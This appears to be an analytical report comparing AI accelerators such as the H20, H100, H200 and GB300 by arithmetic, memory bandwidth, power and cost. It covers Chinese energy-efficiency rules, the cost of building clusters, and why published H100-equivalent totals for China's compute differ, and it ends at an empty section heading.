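NVIDIA reports that the GB300 NVL72 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server. Memory probably explains part of this. If all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights took 4 bits each, they would fill 800 gigabytes, leaving eight H200s about 330 gigabytes for conversations, or 41 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s holding one copy would have about 277 gigabytes left per chip.

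The two systems did not have equally good software setups. Nvidia prepared the setup for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200 itself and cautions that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

The power figure also covers only the chips and their high-bandwidth memory. It leaves out processors, networking and cooling, so the 20-fold advantage per megawatt of chip power may be larger or smaller per megawatt of data-centre power. Adding the same overhead power for every chip would favour the GB300, because its chips draw more power, but including the switches that link 72 chips would count against it. The benchmark also simulates the agents' tool calls instead of running them, so it doesn't measure how fast each system would execute them.

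Other tests suggest that 20 is at the high end. Nvidia's best AgentX result on the same model was a 15-fold advantage per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek v4 B300 vs H200* reports an AgentX speed of 7,692 tokens per second per chip for the B300, the GB300's eight-chip counterpart, at 149 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek v4 H200 vs MI325X* reports 2,497 tokens per second per chip for the H200 at 153 tokens per second per user.

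The B300-to-H200 ratio is about 3. It rises to about 5 at lower speeds (78 tokens per second per user for the B300 and 87 for the H200). Epoch's index puts the GB300 at 1.9 times the B300, which would raise these ratios to about 6 and 9 per chip. The ratios per watt would be lower.

The exact advantage is therefore uncertain, but it is much larger than the ratio of H100e totals. A GB300 has 2.5 times the peak arithmetic throughput of an H100 or H200 but draws more power, so a megawatt of GB300s provides less than 2.5 times as many H100e as a megawatt of H200s. If the megawatt of GB300s can run 20 times as many agents, the H100e count understates its advantage by a factor of at least eight.

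AgentPerf's first results don't include the H100 or the H20, but specifications give a rough idea of how the H20 would compare. Per watt of TDP, the H20 has 1.46 times the H200's memory bandwidth and 0.26 times its arithmetic throughput. GB300s would run about 14 times as many agents per megawatt as H20s if agent work depended only on memory bandwidth, and about 76 times as many if it depended only on arithmetic throughput.

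Even the lower figure may overstate the standard H20's performance. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold the model's 800 gigabytes of weights.

H100-equivalents based on peak arithmetic performance are therefore more reliable for comparing sites that all use eight-chip servers than for comparing an H20 site with a GB300 site.

### China's efficiency guidance

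Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* relays a March 2025 Financial Times report that the H20 failed Chinese energy-efficiency rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, introduced the rules in 2024. It advised companies to use chips that met strict requirements in new data centres and extensions of existing ones. For several months, it had also quietly discouraged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying H20s.

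According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025), two Intel chips, the HL328 and HL388, also failed to meet the rules. Some companies avoided the rules by replacing older chips with H20s in existing data centres. The NDRC wasn't enforcing the rules strictly, and Quartz reported that H20 sales had not suffered.

Nvidia sought a meeting with the head of the NDRC and prepared a modified H20 that would comply with the efficiency rule. TrendForce says the changes would reduce the chip's performance, which makes more sense for such a rule than Harici's claim that they would probably make the chip less efficient. Lowering a chip's clock speed usually reduces its power draw proportionally more than its performance, so performance per watt rises.

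It isn't clear which requirement the H20 failed. The Chinese government's 2024 action plan for greener data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*) is probably related. It requires new and expanded data centres to use servers that reach an "energy-saving level" under two standards, and it contains the PUE limit of 1.25, but it sets no minimum for chips.

The Chinese government's *重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024 年版）* (2024), a list of efficiency levels for equipment, includes ordinary servers but not AI accelerators. A draft of one of the two server standards, the Standardization Administration of China's *Minimum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades for servers* (2023), covers general-purpose servers with one or two main processors and excludes high-performance computing systems, so that standard doesn't seem to apply to the H20 either. The threshold may therefore come from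 the other standard or from the unpublished documents that the Financial Times saw.

There is no sign that the NDRC strictly enforced the guidance against the H20. The American licence requirement stopped sales within weeks of the report, and Chinese officials later gave other reasons for keeping the chip out. The efficiency complaint returned in August 2025, when a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not advanced, safe or environmentally friendly, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025).

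By November 2025 the main criterion for a chip was its country of origin. investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025) reports that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* adds that the guidance covered the H20 and that most large Chinese data centres had received some government money.

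Local governments were meanwhile subsidising electricity for data centres that used less efficient Chinese chips. 莊, relaying another Financial Times report for a Taiwanese news site, writes that Chinese chips were 30% to 50% less energy-efficient than the H20. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used them, but not for those that used foreign chips. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also describes the subsidies as an incentive to use less efficient domestic chips.

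The claim that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less efficient than the H20 can't refer to peak arithmetic per watt, at least for Huawei's 910C. The 910C has about five times the H20's 8-bit peak, so it would have to draw roughly 2,900 to 4,100 watts, several times as much as an H100, to be that inefficient.

The claim is plausible if efficiency is measured as memory bandwidth per watt. Huawei's 910C has about 95% of the H100's bandwidth, so it would be 30% to 50% less efficient than the H20 if it drew about 450 to 640 watts. The H20 would therefore rank above the 910C under an efficiency rule based on memory bandwidth, but below it under one based on arithmetic.

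## Performance per dollar and the cost of a cluster

An H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and an H100 about $25,000, so two H20s cost slightly less than one H100. Per dollar of purchase price, the H20 compares with the H100 as follows:

8-bit arithmetic: (296 ÷ 12,000) ÷ (1,979 ÷ 25,000) = 0.31

memory bandwidth: (4.0 ÷ 12,000) ÷ (3.35 ÷ 25,000) = 2.5

Per dollar, the H20 gives 31% of the H100's arithmetic and 2.5 times its bandwidth. These ratios depend on the H20's price, which is uncertain. At $10,000 per H20, they are 37% and 3.0 times, and at $15,000 they are 25% and 2.0 times. The H20 would have to cost about $3,700 to match the H100's arithmetic per dollar.

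Companies need whole servers, though, and the rest of a server costs about the same whichever chip goes into it. The IFP report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese estimate of about $150,000 for an eight-chip H20 server. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts an H100 server at $270,000, or about $256,000 without parts that AI customers rarely need, such as a top-end main processor. Subtracting the price of the eight chips leaves $54,000 for the H20 server and, using the lower price, $56,000 for the H100 server. Per dollar of server, the H20's rates therefore fall to 0.26 for arithmetic and 2.0 for bandwidth.

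Epoch AI notes that by 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated a lower H100 server price, $190,000, for the biggest cloud companies. At that price, the H20's rates fall to 0.19 and 1.5. Chinese companies could not legally buy H100s, so these rates mainly show how much more a Chinese buyer pays than an American one for the same capacity.

### What an hour of use costs

Total cost of ownership also includes networking, housing and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* builds the cost of a chip-hour from the server's price, power, data-centre space and the cost of capital. A simple version for one chip is:

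cost per hour of use = [(S + N) ÷ (8,760 × L) + P × (h + e)] ÷ u

S is the chip's share of the server price, N is its share of the network between servers, and L is its life in years. P is the power it adds to the site's demand in kilowatts, h and e are the costs of housing and electricity per kilowatt-hour, and u is the share of hours in which the chip has work to do. The conversion rates separately cover how well the chip does that work.

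Adamson and colleagues estimate the network cost from Epoch's data on 41 clusters that trained leading models. Servers made up 71% of the cost of those clusters, the network between them 19%, and energy 10%. If an H100's share of the server cost is $32,000, its share of the network cost is about $8,600. The table applies the same network cost to an H20 and is based on a five-year life, constant use, and the earlier power estimates of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 1.025 per H20. The prices of 13 cents for housing and 7 cents for electricity are illustrative.

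| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of server | $32,000 | $18,750 |
| Share of network | $8,600 | $8,600 |
| Server and network, per hour | $0.93 | $0.62 |
| Housing, per hour | $0.18 | $0.13 |
| Electricity, per hour | $0.10 | $0.07 |
| Total per hour | $1.21 | $0.83 |

The housing figure seems reasonable. Hashrate Index, an industry site, puts the full cost of a new 1,000-chip H100 cluster at roughly $50,000 per chip, including storage and the building. Subtracting the server and network costs leaves $9,400 per chip, or about 21 cents an hour over five years.

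The next table shows the H20's rate per dollar as each cost is added. The training and DeepSeek-R1 columns start from the earlier estimates of 0.20 and 0.30 H100s per chip.

| Costs included | Peak arithmetic | Training | Serving DeepSeek-R1 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Whole server | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Server and network | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
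| All costs | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.7 |

Costs that are the same for every chip put the H20 at a disadvantage, because they are spread over less arithmetic. Housing and electricity change the result very little. Capital makes up 77% of the H100's hourly cost, which fits SemiAnalysis' observation that capital dominates the cost of owning GPUs. Doubling the electricity price would leave the H20's arithmetic rate at 0.22. Interest also has little effect on the comparison, because at 10% a year it raises the capital cost of both chips by about a third.

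Chip lifespan matters more if it differs between the two chips. If a company replaced its H20s after three years but kept its H100s for five, an H20 would cost $1.25 an hour, slightly more than an H100. The H20's bandwidth per dollar would be only 1.2 times the H100's.

SemiAnalysis points out that two clouds with the same hourly price can differ greatly in total cost once customers count downtime, setup and debugging. In the earlier example, a cluster of 13,700 H20s lost 9% of its time to failures, compared with 1.4% for a cluster of 2,048 stronger chips. Adjusting for these losses would lower the H20's arithmetic rate from 0.22 to 0.20.

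On these estimates, an hour of an H20 costs 69% as much as an hour of an H100, so the H20 is cheaper for any job on which it does more than 69% of an H100's work per hour. In the roofline example with Qwen3 32B, it does so when serving fewer than about 64 short conversations at once, or long conversations that fill the memory. On DeepSeek-R1 in large batches, it does less than half the work needed to match the H100's performance per dollar.

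Using rental prices can change the result because they include the owner's profit and rise during shortages. SemiAnalysis's H100 rental index was $2.82 an hour in March 2026, more than twice the ownership cost in the table.

### A cluster to match 100,000 H100s

The next table applies these costs to H20 clusters that would match 100,000 H100s on different measures. Site power includes the servers' other parts, cooling and power conversion.

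| Cluster | Chips | Price of chips | Servers, including chips | Network | Servers and network | Chip TDP | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | $2.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| H20s, same peak arithmetic | 669,000 | $8.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $5.8 billion | $18.3 billion | 267 MW | 685 MW |
| H20s, same training | 500,000 | $6.0 billion | $9.4 billion | $4.3 billion | $13.7 billion | 200 MW | 513 MW |
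| H20s, same DeepSeek-R1 output | 333,000 | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $9.1 billion | 133 MW | 341 MW |
| H20s, same memory bandwidth | 84,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | 34 MW | 86 MW |

Matching the H100s' arithmetic performance with H20s costs $8 billion in chips, compared with $2.5 billion for the H100s. Servers and networking raise the difference from $5.5 billion to about $14 billion. Matching the H100s' memory bandwidth takes 84,000 H20s, and that cluster costs a little over half as much as the H100 cluster.

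The network cost is the least certain part of the H20 totals, because H20s can probably work with less networking. Patel and Nishball report that some cloud companies fit four network adapters to each H100 server instead of eight, which halves the bandwidth and slows some jobs. An H20 sharing an adapter with another H20 would still have over three times as much network bandwidth per operation as an H100 with its own adapter. If halving the number of adapters also halved the network's cost, the cluster of 669,000 H20s would cost about $15.4 billion.

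Patel and Nishball also describe a cheaper layout that puts a switch in the same rack as the servers, so that short copper cables can replace many optical links. It cuts the cost of the network between chips by 35% but causes more congestion. This trade-off may suit H20s better than H100s.

Larger clusters, however, can cost more per chip to network. IFP notes that network costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips, but jump whenever the cluster needs another layer of switches. In a standard network with full bandwidth throughout, going from three layers to four raises the number of switch ports per chip from five to seven.

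The table's site power figure for the H20s may be too high. It is based on 6.6 kilowatts per eight-chip server, but Adamson and colleagues cite a Chinese source that gives 4.2 kilowatts. At the lower figure, the 669,000 H20s would need about 440 megawatts of site power, still more than three times what the H100s need.

### Pairing H20s with cheaper chips

A company can improve these rates by giving the H20 only the work that suits it. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system ByteDance built to do this within each layer of a model. The paper's table of chips sets the price of Nvidia's L20, a small chip for the Chinese market, at 1 and divides each chip's specifications by its relative price. The table's arithmetic figures use peak 16-bit performance.

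| Chip | Price (L20 = 1) | Arithmetic per unit of price (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth per unit of price (GB/s) | Memory per unit of price (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1.00 | 120 | 864 | 48 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 335 | 800 | 44 |
| H20 | 1.85 | 80 | 2,214 | 52 |
| A800 | 2.26 | 138 | 902 | 35 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 187 | 650 | 15 |

Relative to price, the H20 offers the most bandwidth and memory of the five chips and the least arithmetic. It gives 0.43 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H800 and 3.4 times as much bandwidth. Both ratios are higher than in a comparison with a $25,000 H100, because the H800 was more expensive. If an H20 costs $12,000, ByteDance's ratios imply about $34,000 for an H800 and $14,700 for an A800, both near the top of Epoch's ranges.

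MegaScale-Infer handles only decode for mixture-of-experts models. Like StepFun's system for Step-3, it runs attention and the experts on separate groups of chips. Several attention chips feed the same experts, so each expert receives a larger batch. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a batch of 156 tokens is enough to keep an A100 busy if every token uses the same weights. They calculate that, without the larger batches, those 156 tokens would give each of Mixtral 8x22B's experts only 39 tokens and limit the expert layers to 25% utilisation.

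The attention chips would normally sit idle while the expert chips process their part of the work. The system avoids this by splitting each batch into at least three parts and passing them back and forth, so both groups stay busy and data moves between them during computation. It also sets the number of attention chips so that both groups take about the same time.

In the mixed test, H20s handled attention and L40Ss handled the experts. The L40S is a cheap card with slow memory, but it provides four times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H20. On models with 132 to 317 billion weights, the combination produced up to 3.24 times as many tokens per dollar of chip purchase price as the serving software vLLM on H20s alone, and up to 1.86 times as many as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

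Some of that gain comes from the software. On a cluster of identical Nvidia chips, whose memory and NVLink speed match the A800's, MegaScale-Infer produced up to 1.90 times as many tokens per chip as TensorRT-LLM. Zhu and colleagues don't report testing their system on H20s alone, so it is hard to tell how much the L40Ss added.

Chinese companies may also struggle to copy the mix. The L40S performs 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,800, above the 2023 export threshold of 4,800. The L20 was within the limits but offers only 1.5 times the H20's arithmetic performance per dollar.

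### Ant Group's training costs

The most direct evidence on training cost comes from *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025), which describes how Ant Group trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights, on five kinds of chip. The paper doesn't name the chips, but it lists their specifications and a "fair cost" per hour in yuan.

| Device | 16-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Cost per hour (yuan) | Peak per yuan | Likely match |
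|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7.00 | 53 | possibly Huawei's 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.50 | 27 | unclear |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10.00 | 31 | A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.50 | 36 | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 26 | H20 |

At these prices, the H20-like device E gives 72% as much arithmetic per yuan as device D, compared with 22% in the ownership model above. The difference comes almost entirely from the price of D. Ant Group's price for E, 5.64 yuan an hour, is about $0.80, close to the estimate of $0.83. Its price for D, 27.50 yuan an hour, is about $3.80, roughly three times the estimated cost of owning an H100. A shortage of strong chips in China could explain the premium, though it may not be the whole reason, because the Ling Team lists E as the least available device.

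Training on one trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system", a saving of 20%. The number of hours on D follows from its price, and the model uses 28.8 billion weights per token:

6 × 28.8 billion × 1 trillion = 1.73 × 10²³ operations

6.35 million ÷ 27.50 = 231,000 hours

1.73 × 10²³ ÷ (231,000 × 3,600) = 208 trillion operations per second

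That is 21% of D's peak. The Ling Team doesn't say which devices made up the cheaper system. If it used only E, it took about 901,000 chip-hours at 36% utilisation, and each chip did 0.26 times as much work as a D, which would agree with the top of the earlier range for training on H20s. If it used only A, it took 726,000 chip-hours at 18% utilisation, which is also plausible, so the saving can't be credited to the H20.

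The saving also depends on how fast D ran. DeepSeek got 343 trillion operations per second from each H800 in a larger training run, partly by using 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, Ant Group's bill for D would have been about 3.9 million yuan, less than the bill for the cheaper system.

The figures also don't seem to cover the engineering work. The Ling Team had to make several kinds of chip run the same training software, and found that tiny differences between the chips' calculations could add up to noticeably different results over a long run. Even so, the paper shows why a Chinese company might choose weaker chips. If an H20 does a fifth of an H800's training work in an hour, it is cheaper whenever an hour of an H800 costs more than five times as much as an hour of an H20.

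### Cost per million tokens

For inference, SemiAnalysis combines hourly costs with measured speeds in InferenceX, a public benchmark that it updates continuously. The calculation is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

The hourly costs come from a July 2026 survey and assume that a very large cloud company owns the chips. They are $1.17 for an H100, $1.22 for an H200, $1.73 for a B200, $2.26 for a B300, $1.86 for a GB200 and $2.31 for a GB300. Costs have fallen from the earlier Nvidia figures quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO*, which were $1.41 for the H200 and $2.65 for the GB300.

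SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.44 on H100s and $0.10 on B300s when each user receives 45 tokens per second. Those costs imply about 740 tokens per second for each H100 and 6,100 for each B300. The B300 costs 77% less per token than the H100. The page calls it "326% cheaper", but 326% is how much more the H100 costs. At 71 tokens per second per user, the H100 costs 7.4 times as much.

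The B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit throughput and costs 1.9 times as much per hour. Its peak arithmetic per dollar is therefore only 1.3 times the H100's, which is too small a gain to account for a gap this large.

A comparison of the H100 and H200, which have the same peak arithmetic, suggests that memory explains part of the difference. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — H100 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* reports that on the AgentX benchmark, at 82 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 8.8 cents on H100s and 3.7 cents on H200s. The H200s handled about 15 sessions at once, compared with seven on the H100s. At 8 bits, the model's weights would leave about 240 gigabytes for conversations on eight H100s, 370 on eight H20s and 730 on eight H200s. The H20 should therefore have some of the H200's advantage, as long as its arithmetic units are fast enough.

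The list of chips that InferenceX tests, in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, doesn't include the H20, H800 or A800, so a rough cost for the H20 has to come from the earlier rates. If the H20 costs 69% as much per hour as the H100, its hourly cost is about $0.80. At 0.3 times the H100's output on DeepSeek-R1, it would cost 2.3 times as much per token as the H100. At 1.34 times the H100's output, the rate calculated for long conversations with Qwen3 32B, it would cost about half as much per token.

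These cost estimates have a few weaknesses. Patel and colleagues say that the fixed-length tests use random text and don't reuse cached input, so real services should do at least as well. The calculation also leaves out downtime and idle chips, which real services pay for. When prefill and decode run on separate chips, SemiAnalysis divides the output by the number of chips in only one of the two groups, which makes such systems hard to compare with ordinary ones.

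Software can change the results within weeks. In autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compared 11 results with earlier ones for the same platform and model, from one to two months before. Costs had fallen in ten of them, by 21% to 81%. SemiAnalysis also found that three software techniques together raised a B300's output on DeepSeek-R1 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. A comparison between an old chip with mature software and a new one with immature software can therefore go out of date quickly.

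### Can a buyer make up for weak chips with more of them?

IFP argues that limits on individual chips matter less than they seem to, because buyers can link many chips into a cluster. The important measure is then performance per dollar. If a chip has half the performance at half the price, a company can buy twice as many and build a similar cluster at a similar cost.

IFP's main example was the B30A, which had a reported price of about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for the B300. Adamson and colleagues estimate that a B30A cluster with the same total performance as a B300 cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. They weight these by each item's share of a typical cluster's cost:

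0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

IFP later did the same for the H200, using cloud rental prices instead of server prices. An eight-chip H200 server rented for $22.58 an hour and a B300 server for $41.24, but it takes 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server's 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 cluster costs about 1.45 times as much as a B300 cluster with the same performance, so it gives about 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar. Using SemiAnalysis' hourly costs gives nearly the same figure, 73%, which makes IFP's estimate more credible.

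The last two rows of the table show the method applied to a cluster of H20s, using server prices and power figures from Adamson and colleagues. Neither report includes this calculation. Each number is relative to a B300 cluster.

| Cluster | Servers needed | Server cost | Network cost | Energy cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B30A, same arithmetic and bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
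| H200, same arithmetic | 2.25 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| H20, same arithmetic | 15.2 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| H20, same bandwidth | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

IFP's argument therefore holds for the B30A and, with a moderate premium, for the H200. It fails for the H20 in training, where a Chinese company would pay over six times as much for the same peak arithmetic. The H20's better utilisation would reduce that multiple, but probably not below four. In work limited by memory bandwidth, the H20 cluster would be cheaper. The 2023 rule cost companies that wanted to train large models much more than it cost those that mainly needed decode.

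IFP's experts said that most training doesn't need large groups of chips linked by NVLink, though there may be some penalty in clusters of well over 100,000 chips. Few H200 clusters would be that large, but matching 100,000 H100s would take 669,000 H20s.

Inference depends more on these links. Nvidia advertised the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200, and IFP reduces this to a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. It divides by 2 because few companies use 4-bit arithmetic fully, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price. For networking, IFP assumes that a buyer could link many more than eight H200s by NVLink, but Nvidia no longer seems to sell such a system. The price divisor also looks high, since a GB200 costs only 1.5 times as much per hour as an H200, according to SemiAnalysis. Correcting the price alone raises the advantage to 2.8-fold. IFP's own experts estimate an advantage of 2.5 to 5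 times for typical large mixture-of-experts models when the comparison is with ordinary H200 servers.

Blackwell's measured advantage over Hopper in tokens per dollar varies widely. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper chips on DeepSeek-R1 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. On a smaller model, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* reports that tokens cost 55% to 69% less on GB200s than on H100s, which is equivalent to 2.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens per dollar. The advantage would be smaller against H200s. IFP's estimate of near parity may therefore be about right for small models, but it is much too low for large models served quickly on racks of 72 linked chips.

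Energy is only about a tenth of a cluster's cost, so inefficient chips don't weaken IFP's argument much as long as a site can get the electricity. The B30A's estimated energy cost of 0.8 is doubtful, though. Adamson and colleagues based it on the H20, which draws less power because Nvidia removed most of its arithmetic capacity. Two B30As would have the same silicon as one B300 and should draw about as much power. Raising the energy cost to 1.1 would increase the total only from 1.24 to 1.27.

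The argument also depends on a company being able to buy as many chips as it can pay for. A cluster of 669,000 H20s would take about 45% of all the H20s Nvidia sold to China. Each H20 uses a full-size Hopper die, so the cluster would need as many dies as 669,000 H100s. IFP itself warns that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same manufacturing capacity, and that Nvidia earns less per wafer on chips for China. Nvidia might not sell that many H20s at $12,000 while other customers were waiting for Blackwells.

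Licences can also limit supply. A buyer at its limit, such as the reported 100,000 chips under the H200 licences, can't make up for weaker chips by ordering more, so performance per chip matters again.

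## Why published totals for the same fleet disagree

The reference fleet of January 2025 equals from about 280,000 to 1.4 million H100s, depending on the measure. The table converts the fleet's one million H20s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s by each measure.

| Measure | H20s | A800s | H800s | Fleet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 121,000 | 116,000 | 1,237,000 |
| Peak arithmetic | 150,000 | 38,000 | 116,000 | 304,000 |
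| Training | 150,000–260,000 | 38,000 | 93,000–116,000 | 281,000–414,000 |
| Prefill | 150,000–330,000 | 38,000 | 116,000 | 304,000–484,000 |
| Decode | 300,000–1.2 million | 60,000 | 116,000 | 476,000–1.4 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 million | 72,000 | 116,000 | 1.38 million |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 million | 121,000 | 116,000 | 1.44 million |
| H100s for the same money | 480,000 | 58,000 | 139,000 | 677,000 |
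| H100s on the same site power | 732,000 | 89,000 | 116,000 | 937,000 |

The last two rows show how many H100s the same money or electricity would support, rather than how much work the fleet can do. The money comparison is based on assumed prices of $12,000 for an H20 or A800, $30,000 for an H800 and $25,000 for an H100. An analyst who knew only that the fleet needed 1.3 gigawatts and assumed it consisted of H100s would estimate 937,000, three times the total by peak arithmetic. The row for the number of chips also shows how many H100s would fit in the same server space, because every server holds eight chips of either kind.

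Converting by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic throughput raises the H20 total eightfold but the fleet total only 4.5-fold, because an H800 counts as one H100 by either measure.

### Errors in the count are smaller

Epoch AI's quarterly data put total H20 sales at 1.50 million. Adding up the low ends of the quarterly intervals gives 1.18 million, and the high ends give 1.89 million. That range is generous, since every quarter's error would have to go in the same direction to reach either end. Even so, the H100-equivalents do not come close to overlapping when this range is converted by peak arithmetic throughput (177,000 to 283,000) and by memory bandwidth (1.4 to 2.3 million).

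The next table compares this with other reasons two totals can differ. Each ratio is the higher result divided by the lower one. The count interval is the typical factor of 1.5 in either direction.

| Reason for the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth instead of peak arithmetic, H20s only | 8.0 |
| All the computing power China can use, instead of its legal foreign purchases | 6.1 |
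| Memory bandwidth instead of peak arithmetic, reference fleet | 4.5 |
| Top instead of bottom of the count interval | 2.25 |
| Sparse peak for one chip and dense peak for the other | 2.0 |
| Highest instead of lowest training rate for the H20 | 1.7 |
| H20s sold by April 2025 instead of January 2025 | 1.5 |
| PCIe instead of SXM version of the H100 as the reference | 1.3 |

Better sales data would narrow the count interval, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between arithmetic and bandwidth.

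Counts can differ by much more than a factor of 1.5 when analysts include different products. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Epoch's data include only about 533,000 H20s for that year. The two sources' Huawei counts are much closer, at 812,000 and 800,000 chips.

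One likely reason is that IDC counted smaller Nvidia cards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers only flagship chips, so it leaves out gaming cards and treats sales of the lower-grade L40 as zero. Smuggling can't explain most of the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in only about 280,000 chips in 2025. If all the extra cards were H20s, they would add about 250,000 H100e and more than double the H20 total.

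### What each published total counted

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million, or 14%. Both convert chips to H100e using peak arithmetic performance, so the difference comes from which chips they include.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, but not smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In ChinaTalk's data, the chips that Epoch includes add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. Other Chinese chips and 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips bring that to 1.8 million, or 9%. Rented chips add another million.

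A group of chips' share of the total also depends on the measure used to convert them. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's computing power. China's total counts the H20s as about 220,000 H100e, although they cost almost $18 billion, enough to buy 720,000 H100s. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s alone would equal 1.8 million H100s, and the smuggled share would fall below a fifth.

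A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on demand, also came to 2.8 million H100e. In it, ChinaTalk calculates that serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H20s at the arithmetic conversion rate of 0.15, 790,000 at the 0.3 measured for DeepSeek-R1, or 200,000 at the bandwidth rate of 1.2. China's actual stock of 1.5 million H20s could therefore be slightly too small or more than seven times the number needed.

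*The H20 Problem*, which IFP published in April 2025, concerned chips on order rather than a fleet in use. IFP divided $16 billion of reported orders by $12,000 to get 1.33 million H20s, then used a different measure for each of its main comparisons:

- The claim that the order was over six times the size of Colossus used the number of chips. By peak arithmetic, the two were about the same size, and by memory bandwidth the order was eight times as large.
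- The claim that the H20 was 20% faster at inference roughly matches its advantage in bandwidth.
- For the legal case, IFP used 32-bit arithmetic. US rules restrict exports for any Chinese "supercomputer" that exceeds 200 petaflops at that precision within a set volume. About 2,700 H20s reach the limit, so the buyers would have had to spread the order over almost 500 sites to stay below it. Those 2,700 chips have the arithmetic of only about 400 H100s.

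Six months later, IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) made the H20 look much weaker, calling the B30A more than 12 times as powerful. That matches the ratio of the two chips' total processing performance (TPP), which is 12.7 with the B30A in 4-bit mode. The ratio is 8.4 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips have equal memory bandwidth. IFP's two descriptions of the H20 don't contradict each other, but combining them would imply that a B30A is worth about 15 H100s at inference, which no specification supports.

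McGuire's comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations also uses TPP. He charts memory bandwidth separately and accepts that it often matters more than TPP for inference. But he totals annual production by TPP alone, so his finding that Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia applies only to arithmetic throughput.

McGuire also considers a case in which China receives three million H200s in one year. They would have 13 times the arithmetic performance of all its H20s and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 licensing rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. A million H200s would have 4.5 times the arithmetic performance of China's H20s but only four-fifths of their memory bandwidth, so which fleet counts as larger would depend on the measure used.

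As an alternative to H100e totals, Epoch AI also uses its sales data to estimate the total memory bandwidth of the chips that companies have shipped. It separates H100s from H200s by modeling the shift from one to the other, using six public data points.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips

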